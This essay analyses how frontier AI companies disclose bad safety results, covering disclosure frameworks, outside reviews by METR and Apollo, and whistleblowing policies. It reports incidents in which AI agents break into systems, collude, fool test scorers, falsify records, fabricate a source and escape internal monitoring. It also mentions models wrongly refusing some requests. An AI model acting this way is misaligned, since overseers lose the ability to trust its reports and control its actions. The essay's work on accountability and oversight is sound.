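In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting, and the new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release work that could help competitors or that compared its Gemini models unfavorably with theirs. One employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than its rivals, but had also blocked one about weaknesses in ChatGPT because the paper might seem hostile.

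A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company does not block papers about security vulnerabilities and still publishes hundreds of papers a year. According to this person, the new rules spared researchers from working on papers that would never be approved. Days earlier, DeepMind had let its interpretability team publish the autoencoder results. That decision is compatible with the new rules, since the results reflected badly on a research method and did not hurt Gemini's reputation.

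The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. Wired reported that December that his parting message to colleagues described a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. People familiar with the matter told the magazine that OpenAI had become more guarded about research on AI's economic harms. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects but, as the leading builder of AI, also had to take responsibility for solving the problems. A spokesperson defended the team's work as rigorous. A manager who wants to avoid awkward economic findings has much the same motive to avoid awkward safety findings, though job losses are not a safety result in the narrow sense.

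Both accounts rest largely on unnamed sources. The evidence is firmer for what OpenAI now calls the "wiki incident". In spring 2026 its agents took over DSEwiki, a German software developers' site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, and left roughly 17,000 posts. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their findings in September. OpenAI officials had known about the episode and decided not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

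The explanation is not absurd. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European code OpenAI had signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. But "similar to something we've already reported" is a dangerous reason for silence, because a problem that keeps happening after the company has announced it is more worrying than the first occurrence.

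OpenAI published a disclosure framework on 16 September, along with six new reports. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*) and that it had often waited until it could put several cases into one report. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and senior safety staff decide whether to publish it. The target is six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation, with no fixed time for a complex one, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

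OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six reports as covering behaviour from the previous six months, but the earliest case dated from October 2025. In that case, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, a model that could not find a public source for an answer uploaded a file to the internet and tried to cite it. The public learned of this about eleven months later. The newspaper adds that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

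### Why the number of admissions misleads

The number of bad safety results a company publishes doesn't measure how dangerous its systems are or how honest it is, because outsiders rarely know how many tests it ran. Suppose one company runs 1,000 tests, gets 50 bad results and publishes ten of them. Another runs 40 tests, gets two bad results and publishes both. The first company has published five times as many bad results as the second, but has also hidden 40. The second may have missed many problems because it ran so few tests.

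Bowman and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that much of companies' work on testing alignment "either isn't published or is published with significant delays". OpenAI warned readers not to treat its six reports as evidence of how often its models misbehave. In one of the six, it found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its own work. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many summaries OpenAI checked.

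Anthropic's July disclosure was better in this respect. The three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But most of those runs may never have had a route to the internet, so the more relevant figure is the rate among runs where Claude could have attacked a real system, which may be far higher.

### What to infer from silence

When a company publishes nothing bad about a model, an outsider has to decide how reassured to be. The answer depends on how likely the company would have been to publish a serious flaw if there was one. Call that probability *d*, and let *q* be the outsider's initial estimate that the model has a serious flaw. Assuming the company never reports a flaw that doesn't exist, the probability of a flaw given silence is:

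*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)]

Silence is much more reassuring from a company that usually publishes its bad results. If *q* is 0.5 and the company would publish 90% of the time, silence lowers the estimate to 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09. If the company would publish only 20% of the time, silence lowers it only to 0.40 / 0.90, or about 0.44.

A company can publish a flaw only if it finds it, so *d* is the chance that its tests catch the flaw multiplied by the chance that it then tells the public. A company that catches half of serious flaws and publishes 90% of what it catches has a *d* of 0.45, as does one that catches 90% and publishes half. Silence from either leaves the estimate at about 0.35, and an outsider can't tell from it whether the problem is weak testing or concealment.

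Incidents that outsiders uncover can be used to estimate roughly how often a company discloses its safety problems. If outsiders uncover ten incidents that the company knew about, and it had already disclosed seven of them, a reasonable first guess is that it discloses 70%. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of its 2026 incidents only after other people had made them public, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages. The estimate will be biased, because outsiders can find incidents that affect other people's websites more easily than bad test results on a company's own computers. A company has less reason to disclose results that nobody else can find, so it probably discloses a smaller share of them.

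### Why the market does not force everything out

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom offered a hopeful answer to this problem in separate 1981 papers. They considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers at no cost. Sellers with the best products disclose their quality, so buyers think less of everyone who stays silent. The best of the remaining sellers then gain by disclosing too, and this continues until only those with the worst products stay silent. Buyers can therefore take silence as a sign of the worst quality. The attacker in the security game described earlier uses the same reasoning to infer weakness from silence.

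This works only if buyers know that the seller has the information. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens when they don't. Some sellers are silent because they have nothing to report, and sellers with bad news can hide among them. Imagine a safety test with scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and let *p* be the probability, in outsiders' eyes, that the company ran it. If the company wants outsiders to think as well of it as possible, it will hide any score below:

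100 × [√(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)] / *p*

If outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the company ran the test, the company hides scores below about 41. At 90% the cut-off falls to about 24, and at 100% it falls to zero. The company's character is the same in all three cases, and only outsiders' confidence that a result exists changes.

Frontier AI companies are usually in Dye's situation. Outsiders don't know which tests a company ran on a model, and companies keep inventing new ones. When a test is missing from a company's published results, outsiders can't tell whether nobody thought of it or the company disliked the result. A public list of tests, made in advance, would make it much harder to hide bad results this way.

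### What a register of tests can reveal

Medicine shows that such a list can work well. Drug companies seeking approval in the United States have to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials and submit the results, whether or not a journal publishes them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) used the FDA's files as a complete list. They searched the medical journals for each of 74 trials, which covered 12 antidepressants and 12,564 patients.

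| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Of the 51 trials published in journals, 48, or 94%, seemed to show that the drug worked. In the agency's files the proportion was 51%. The published trials also exaggerated the size of the drugs' effect by 32% overall. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing studies or the journals had rejected them, but they could still measure the gap because they had a complete list of studies.

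System cards could mislead readers in the same way as the 11 trials that the FDA judged negative but journal articles presented as positive. The FDA's reviewers judged each trial by the measure its sponsor had named in advance, while the articles could emphasise whatever had come out well. An AI company could similarly run several versions of a test and report the one in which its model behaved best. A useful register would therefore record how the company will score each test, as well as the test's name.

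Unlike drug trials, AI testing does much of its best work by exploration. Somebody notices odd behaviour and invents a test for it that afternoon. A rule against unregistered tests would discourage this kind of work. Companies could instead register new tests at any time, with the date, so that readers know which tests a company planned before seeing the model and which it thought of afterwards.

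### Criteria for reporting bad results

These considerations suggest five checkable criteria. An assessor would apply them to one named model or one twelve-month period, using only published documents, and write "no evidence" for any criterion the documents don't cover.

| Criterion | How to mark it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing a model, the company published a dated list of the safety tests it would run | Yes or no; then the percentage of listed tests with a published result | Try the tests privately first and list the ones the model passes |
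| A written policy commits it to publishing failed methods, bad findings about models and failures of procedure | 0 to 3, counting only those with a deadline for every case | Put awkward cases in whichever category has the loosest deadline |
| The system card repeats the safety measures reported for the previous model | Percentage repeated with the same method | Train the model on the tests, or keep only those that no longer tell models apart |
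| Every redaction has a stated reason | Percentage with a reason | Give the same vague reason each time |
| Each incident report dates the event, its discovery and its publication | Percentage with all three dates, and the longest delay | Define "discovery" as the end of a long investigation |

OpenAI's September framework would get 0 out of 3 on the written policy. It covers misbehaviour by models, but it sets no deadline for complex cases and does not promise to publish research methods that failed. The mark is harsh, since OpenAI had just set itself deadlines measured in days, and an assessor should note that partial progress beside it. But complex cases probably include the most serious ones, so the missing deadline matters. Anthropic's July report does well on dates. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic found all three cases on 24 July and published the report six days later.

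Repeating the same measures from model to model makes it harder for a company to drop a test quietly when the results get worse, and it makes scores comparable. Bowman and colleagues cautioned that the absolute values of their scores meant nothing, because they depended heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Only differences between models tested in the same way were informative. Sonnet 4.5's perfect score shows that repetition alone is not enough. Unless the company also reports how often the model recognised that it was being tested, a reader may mistake better recognition for better behaviour. Anthropic's finding about training on test-like cases is a reason to also include some tests that the people training the model have never seen.

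### Objections

Some results are dangerous to publish in full. A description of how a model evades its monitors might help people misuse it, and an account of a break-in might expose the victim to more attacks. These risks are a good reason to delay or shorten a report, but seldom a reason to hide that the problem exists. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations three days before publishing, and it described the attack methods only in general terms. A company can usually disclose the date, model, severity and type of failure without explaining how to reproduce it, and can show the rest to an outside evaluator.

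Companies also have a legitimate concern about trade secrets, because publishing a failed method helps competitors avoid repeating expensive experiments. A short, fixed embargo deals with much of this concern, but findings about a model in use need a shorter limit than findings about research methods. While a six-month delay may do little harm to a theoretical paper, it is far too long for a flaw in a deployed model. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only about two months after Opus 4.5, so with a six-month embargo the public might not learn about a flaw until several versions later.

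The most serious objection is that companies suffer for being candid. When OpenAI published its six reports, ITPro described them as adding to a "constant flow" of stories about rogue AI. In a report on misalignment, OpenAI had written that the industry could not responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Florida's attorney general used that position against the company, and would have had less to use if it had said nothing. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* quotes him as saying that if Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meant what he said about slowing down, "he can join our ask to the court".

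A purely self-interested company will disclose a flaw when the damage from disclosure is smaller than the damage from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. If disclosure would damage its reputation by 10 units and exposure by 30, it will disclose only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above one in three. The chance that a bad internal test result will be exposed is probably much lower. Outsiders can make disclosure more likely by criticising voluntary admissions less severely, treating concealment more harshly, or making discovery more likely.

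An assessor can credit a company for disclosing a flaw without excusing the flaw, by giving one mark for how dangerous the company's conduct was and a separate one for how promptly and fully it reported that conduct. Anthropic would score badly on conduct for letting Claude break into three organisations, but well on reporting because it found the cases itself and published them within a week.

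## Whether outsiders can check that the bad news is complete

Anthropic found its three break-ins by searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and most readers had to trust that there were no others. An outside reviewer with access to the runs could have repeated the search. AI companies now allow some reviews of this kind, but they usually set the terms themselves, and those terms determine how far readers can rely on a review that finds no problems.

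### How a review can test candour

A reviewer can test a company's candour by comparing its public statements with its internal records. The company can undermine this test by choosing a lenient reviewer, paying one who will want the next contract, withholding damaging records, or cutting findings from the report. If the reviewer is allowed to object only in private, outsiders won't know about the objection.

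How records are chosen matters at least as much as how many a reviewer sees. If 3% of a company's test runs contain a problem it has not disclosed, a reviewer who draws 100 runs at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the company picks the runs, the chance may be zero. Random sampling is much less useful for rare failures. Anthropic's break-ins involved only six runs, so a random sample of 100 would have had about a 0.4% chance of including one. To find something that rare, a reviewer has to search all the records, and probably needs staff to explain where to look.

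### Anthropic's rules

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. It requires a risk report every three to six months and sets out how an external review of one should work:

1. Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues, and usually from some trusted outsiders.
2. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead.
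3. They send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.
4. Anthropic picks a reviewer, consulting the board and obtaining the trust's approval. The reviewer must understand how safety tests can mislead and have no financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review, and their superiors, must have no close personal ties to its staff.
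5. The reviewer gets the report within a week of the board. Anthropic may cut only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. It asks for public comments within 30 days.
6. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information and reasons well, and says where it disagrees. It also judges the cuts in the public version, including whether any of them bear on a disagreement.
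7. The reviewer publishes its findings. It may not reveal confidential information, but it is otherwise free to criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct.

The reviewer's right to publish is strong, but Anthropic rarely has to grant it. A review is compulsory only when two conditions are both met. First, the report covers a model that Anthropic believes could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that is dramatically speeding up AI progress. Second, Anthropic's own executives, board or trust judge that the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not tell whether to agree with it. A report with no important cuts therefore needs no review, even if the tests behind it were poor. The trust can ask for a review at any time, but that review may stay private. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and could object if the public version hides too much.

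The review also starts late, after the executives have made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to move the review ahead of the board's. The rules entitle the reviewer to the report and some answers to questions, but not to access to models, logs or staff. They do not specify who pays or require Anthropic to respond to the review in writing. Roughly once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

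### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has let METR review its risk reports since a trial run in October 2025, before the policy required any. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, argued that the risk of its deployed models contributing to a catastrophe on their own initiative was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR had seen drafts with and without the redactions, so it knew what the public version left out.

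Two later cases show how a company's report can change under criticism. In March 2026 METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. In May METR (2026) published both its original and updated reviews of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR originally judged that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and its updated review took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. If METR had published only the final reviews, readers might have thought that Anthropic's original reports needed no changes.

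In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report that contained a good deal of bad news. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz was alarmed by several sections, including one about unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

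METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Anthropic had relied more heavily on its safeguards and alignment training, which METR found much less convincing. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Limited capability is a temporary protection, so if METR is right, a more capable model with the same safeguards could pose a much higher risk.

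METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the public report gave too favourable an impression on at least one important point. But Anthropic had given METR those examples, and METR was able to tell the public how they had changed its view. An assessor should mark the public report down for the omission and give Anthropic credit for allowing METR to reveal it.

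### When rivals test each other

A competitor has less reason than a non-profit to go easy on a company. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Each ran its in-house tests through the other's developer API, and each relaxed some of its own safety filters so that the other's tests would work. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Most of its evidence came from thousands of simulated conversations between a version of Claude and the models. A second Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. OpenAI's parallel report describes tests of whether Claude models followed the right instructions when instructions conflicted, resisted attempts to get around their safety training, made things up, or schemed.

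Bowman and colleagues found no model "egregiously misaligned" from either company, but they saw worrying behaviour in all of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly dangerous requests, sometimes after only a direct question. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 were especially likely to encourage simulated users who seemed delusional. OpenAI's o3 did best overall, although it wrongly refused about 4% of requests in a set of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Bowman and colleagues are inconsistent about o4-mini. In their summary, they rate it at least as well aligned as Anthropic's models, but they later group it with the models that did worse on many measures.

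The exercise was a poor check on completeness. Both companies tested models that were already on sale, so neither could learn what the other had found but not disclosed, or how its unreleased models behaved. Anthropic could not use tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning, and it left out o3-pro because its tools did not work with that model. The companies exchanged results before publishing to avoid misunderstandings, but each knew that the other was about to publish findings about its models, which may have encouraged some tact. OpenAI noted in its introduction that GPT-5, released after the tests, had improved on several of the weaknesses. A company can nearly always say this when a review covers only released models, because it has usually released a newer one by the time the results are published.

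### What outsiders added after the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July and called its findings preliminary (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no date, while other AI executives were demanding details.

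OpenAI then brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. They published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the table's right-hand column, the last row comes from OpenAI's summary and the other rows come from the outside investigation.

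| Question | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | What the public knew by 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | No number | About 700 |
| Did they work together? | Not mentioned | Yes: about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files |
| What did they want? | The answers to a test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scorer |
| Did they try to hide what they did? | Not mentioned | Yes: about 7% of the records examined contained small falsifications |
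| When did OpenAI first have a warning? | Its security team had found the activity, with no date | A team saw related behaviour in late May, but the alert that exposed the break-in came on 19 July |

The outside investigation added detail and also changed the account of the agents' motive. For anyone who relies on tests to judge whether a model is safe, hundreds of agents working out how to deceive the scorer are a worse sign than an agent stealing answers. OpenAI's August summary still called looking up solutions a primary driver, though it also described the agents' interest in the scorer.

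Concealment doesn't explain the whole gap between July and August. In July, OpenAI had known for only a day that its agents were responsible, so it was probably unaware of much that it left out. It also disclosed some of the missing facts before the investigators published, including the agents' communication, which its staff described at a security conference on 5 August. But by then OpenAI knew that outsiders were reading the records, so it's unclear how much it would have disclosed otherwise.

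OpenAI itself disclosed the most embarrassing fact about its management, the missed warning in May. The investigators could not have established it, because OpenAI had limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July. That limit also ruled out the agents' takeover of the German wiki that spring. The agreed questions excluded whether the incident was part of a pattern, how well the safeguards worked, and how OpenAI had handled its own investigation. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman about evidence of a wider campaign than OpenAI had disclosed and reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing.

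Within those limits, the investigators did check whether the records were complete. OpenAI first gave them records from about 285 agents, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The original plan was for a two-day visit, but the investigators pointed out gaps in drafts of their report, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more records, bringing the total to about 1,300 agents. The investigators say the later visits led them to expand and revise the report significantly. With the larger set, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the sender of each in the records. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

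The investigators still could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. They had six days on site and far more text than three people could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was awkward because agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Forlini also notes that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt the company had given the agents.

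CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported in October that a separate review by METR and Redwood had found several ways for agents to escape OpenAI's internal monitoring. The public got a broad summary of the 61 pages OpenAI received. The reviewers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had cut, and they had not verified OpenAI's claim that it had fixed the flaws affecting its working safeguards.

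### OpenAI's promise of embedded assessors

On 12 September, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, Altman said that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. He called this "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. As of early December 2026 OpenAI had only partly kept the promise, because the outside assessors it was admitting had far less access than an employee has.

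Six people from Apollo will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks like contract work. He also points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments, which is what an outsider judging its safety culture would most like to know.

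Apollo's terms are the most informative. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That rule could easily deter an employee with a serious concern.

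Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that no assessor could read the Slack messages OpenAI's staff send each other. This suggests testing "employee-like access" by whether an assessor can read the same internal messages as an ordinary researcher and can talk to colleagues without permission. OpenAI fails both parts of this test. It replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

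Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams as well. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism, acknowledging in a footnote that METR's assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that the assessments also support its commitments under a White House accord. This makes them weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do without political pressure.

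### Reviewers who need the company's goodwill

METR takes no payment from OpenAI for its assessments, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the Hugging Face investigation. It depends more on companies giving it access. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that knowing a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

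The admission was unusually frank. It also raises a question about Anthropic's rules, under which a reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not depend entirely on AI companies' continued cooperation. METR's revenue doesn't, but METR is known for looking inside AI companies and would lose much of its influence if they all stopped letting it in. Its contacts at the companies may also be vulnerable. OpenAI dismissed the investigators' technical contact in October, for reasons the two sides dispute.

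Readers can allow for this dependence by treating a reviewer's criticism as stronger evidence than its praise. Suppose a reviewer who needs the company's goodwill approves 95% of sound risk reports and 60% of unsound ones, and a reader initially gives a report a 50% chance of being sound. Approval raises that chance only to 61%, but criticism lowers it to 11%. On this reasoning, METR's blunt remarks about Anthropic's report deserve more weight than its agreement that the risk was low.

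Companies have legitimate reasons to control access. They worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival, and an evaluator with an employee's access is as much of a security risk as an employee. Confidentiality agreements and company-owned laptops address much of that worry without requiring the company to choose the evaluator's questions.

An airline doesn't decide whether anyone investigates its crashes, or which week of events investigators may examine. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Illinois law will require large developers to commission independent audits from 2028. But each developer will hire its own auditor, and the audits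 will cover compliance, so they may not reveal whether the developer has disclosed all its bad results.

### Criteria for outside review

The table applies four checkable criteria to Anthropic's written rules and to three reviews of OpenAI. "No evidence" means the published terms don't show whether a criterion is met.

| Criterion | Anthropic's rules | Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI monitoring review | Apollo at OpenAI |
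|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the terms stop the company from cutting a finding because it is unfavourable? | Yes | No | No evidence | Yes |
| Can the reviewer say publicly whether the cuts affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Do the terms give the reviewer records and staff interviews as well as the company's own report? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with approved staff |
| Must the company answer the findings in writing? | No | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

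Anthropic's rules are strong on publication but weak on access, although it has given METR material besides the reports, so its reviewers may see more than the rules suggest. OpenAI's first two reviews gave reviewers good access but left OpenAI with more control over the text. The Hugging Face investigation fails the first criterion because OpenAI could cut any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work, though that doesn't mean it cut anything merely for being unfavourable.

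The best evidence about redactions would be a numbered list giving the subject of each cut and the reason for it. METR provides a simpler alternative near the top of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, none of the companies cut anything important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but METR would damage its reputation by signing a false statement.

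A company could pass all four tests by inviting a reviewer to study something harmless. An assessor can guard against this by comparing the questions the reviewer wanted to ask with the ones the company accepted. METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents before it finished its work at OpenAI. Six of the seven agreed questions had close equivalents in the proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreed questions left out three of the proposal's topics: whether the misbehaviour was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

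A company can easily fake a written response with a page of thanks and general promises. The response should count only if the company goes through the reviewer's criticisms one by one and says whether it accepts each, what it will change and by when. The next reviewer can then check whether the company made those changes.

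## What a whistleblowing policy says and how to read one

A company's staff see far more than outside reviewers, who see only the records and people the company lets them see. A whistleblowing policy sets out what should happen when a staff member thinks something is wrong. By June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier AI companies that had published a policy for reporting AI safety problems. The easiest way to compare the two policies is to follow the same report through each.

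### A report at OpenAI

OpenAI (2026) published a 13-page *Raising Concerns Policy* on 12 January, replacing a three-page one from October 2024. It covers everyone who works for the company, including contractors, and divides their reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or company policy, or endangering people at work. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society.

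Suppose an engineer discovers that OpenAI is about to release a model without running a test that its Preparedness Framework requires. OpenAI would prefer the engineer to raise this in ordinary meetings, because safety questions need a lot of context. But the engineer can go to the Compliance team at any time, either directly or through the anonymous Integrity Line.

What happens next, and much of what OpenAI promises, depends on whether Compliance classifies the report as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI gives non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, but it treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct. The engineer knows that nobody ran the test but may not know whether somebody skipped it on purpose.

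| Stage | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | OpenAI aims for two business days | No deadline |
| Who handles it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with subject-matter experts |
| What they try to establish | Whether anyone broke the law or a policy | Whether the right people are deciding, with enough information |
| Possible results | Discipline, or changes to company procedures | No further action, or escalation to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a board committee |
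| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | A message when the review ends |
| Later check for retaliation | Possible after 30 to 45 days in some cases | None promised |

OpenAI writes that the safety review is "not considered a formal investigation". The reviewers look at how the company made a decision, not whether it was right. One argument for this limit is that competent people disagree about safety, and a compliance officer probably shouldn't overrule the researchers who understand a model. But if the engineer's complaint is that senior leaders had all the information and went ahead anyway, compliance could find that the right people made the decision and close the case.

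The difference between the two tracks is easy to miss. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed the new policy in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). The review counts the two-day and 30-day deadlines among the major improvements but doesn't mention that they apply only to misconduct.

OpenAI's ban on retaliation is broader. It protects anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention, even if nobody has broken a law. It also covers subtle retaliation, such as deliberately isolating someone. But it excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how an employer would probably describe a bad review that followed a report. AIWI also warns that staff may not be able to enforce a promise in a company policy in court, because American technology companies usually employ people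 at will.

### The same report at Anthropic

Anthropic's *RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy* is much narrower, covering only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). An engineer could use it to report that Anthropic had skipped a test the RSP requires, but to raise a concern about a danger the RSP doesn't address, they would need the company's general whistleblowing policy, which outsiders can't read. Anthropic first published the noncompliance policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026, and the current public file dates from March.

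The scope of the policy therefore changes with the RSP. The February revision matched version 3.0, and Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July. If Anthropic drops a requirement from the RSP, ignoring it is no longer a reportable breach. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern avoids this problem because it doesn't require a rule to have been broken.

Reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that staff can file them anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. But this officer also helps decide whether Anthropic can deploy a model, so an engineer who thinks a release broke the rules may be reporting it to one of the people who approved it. Under the December version, reports about the officer's behaviour went to Anthropic's president instead. That removes the most obvious conflict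 of interest, although the president is also an Anthropic executive.

Anthropic's board gets quarterly updates, which is an advantage over OpenAI's policy. At OpenAI, Compliance decides case by case whether a safety concern should reach a board committee. Anthropic does less for the person who files a report. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 0 out of 10 for acknowledging reports within seven days and 0 for giving feedback within three months. Anthropic may tell the public about a breach, but the policy doesn't require it to.

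Informal conversations do not count as reports. This is partly sensible, since the February revision also gave staff a way to ask informally about a possible breach, and they may ask more freely if a question doesn't start a formal process. But an engineer who mentions the missing test to a manager may wrongly believe they have reported it. Any count of reports the board receives would presumably also exclude informal questions.

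### Whom staff may tell outside the company

Both companies have good policies on reporting to outside authorities. OpenAI's staff may do so without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they report in good faith. The authorities it lists include Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and California's attorney general. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for explaining outside channels and the right to use them independently of internal ones.

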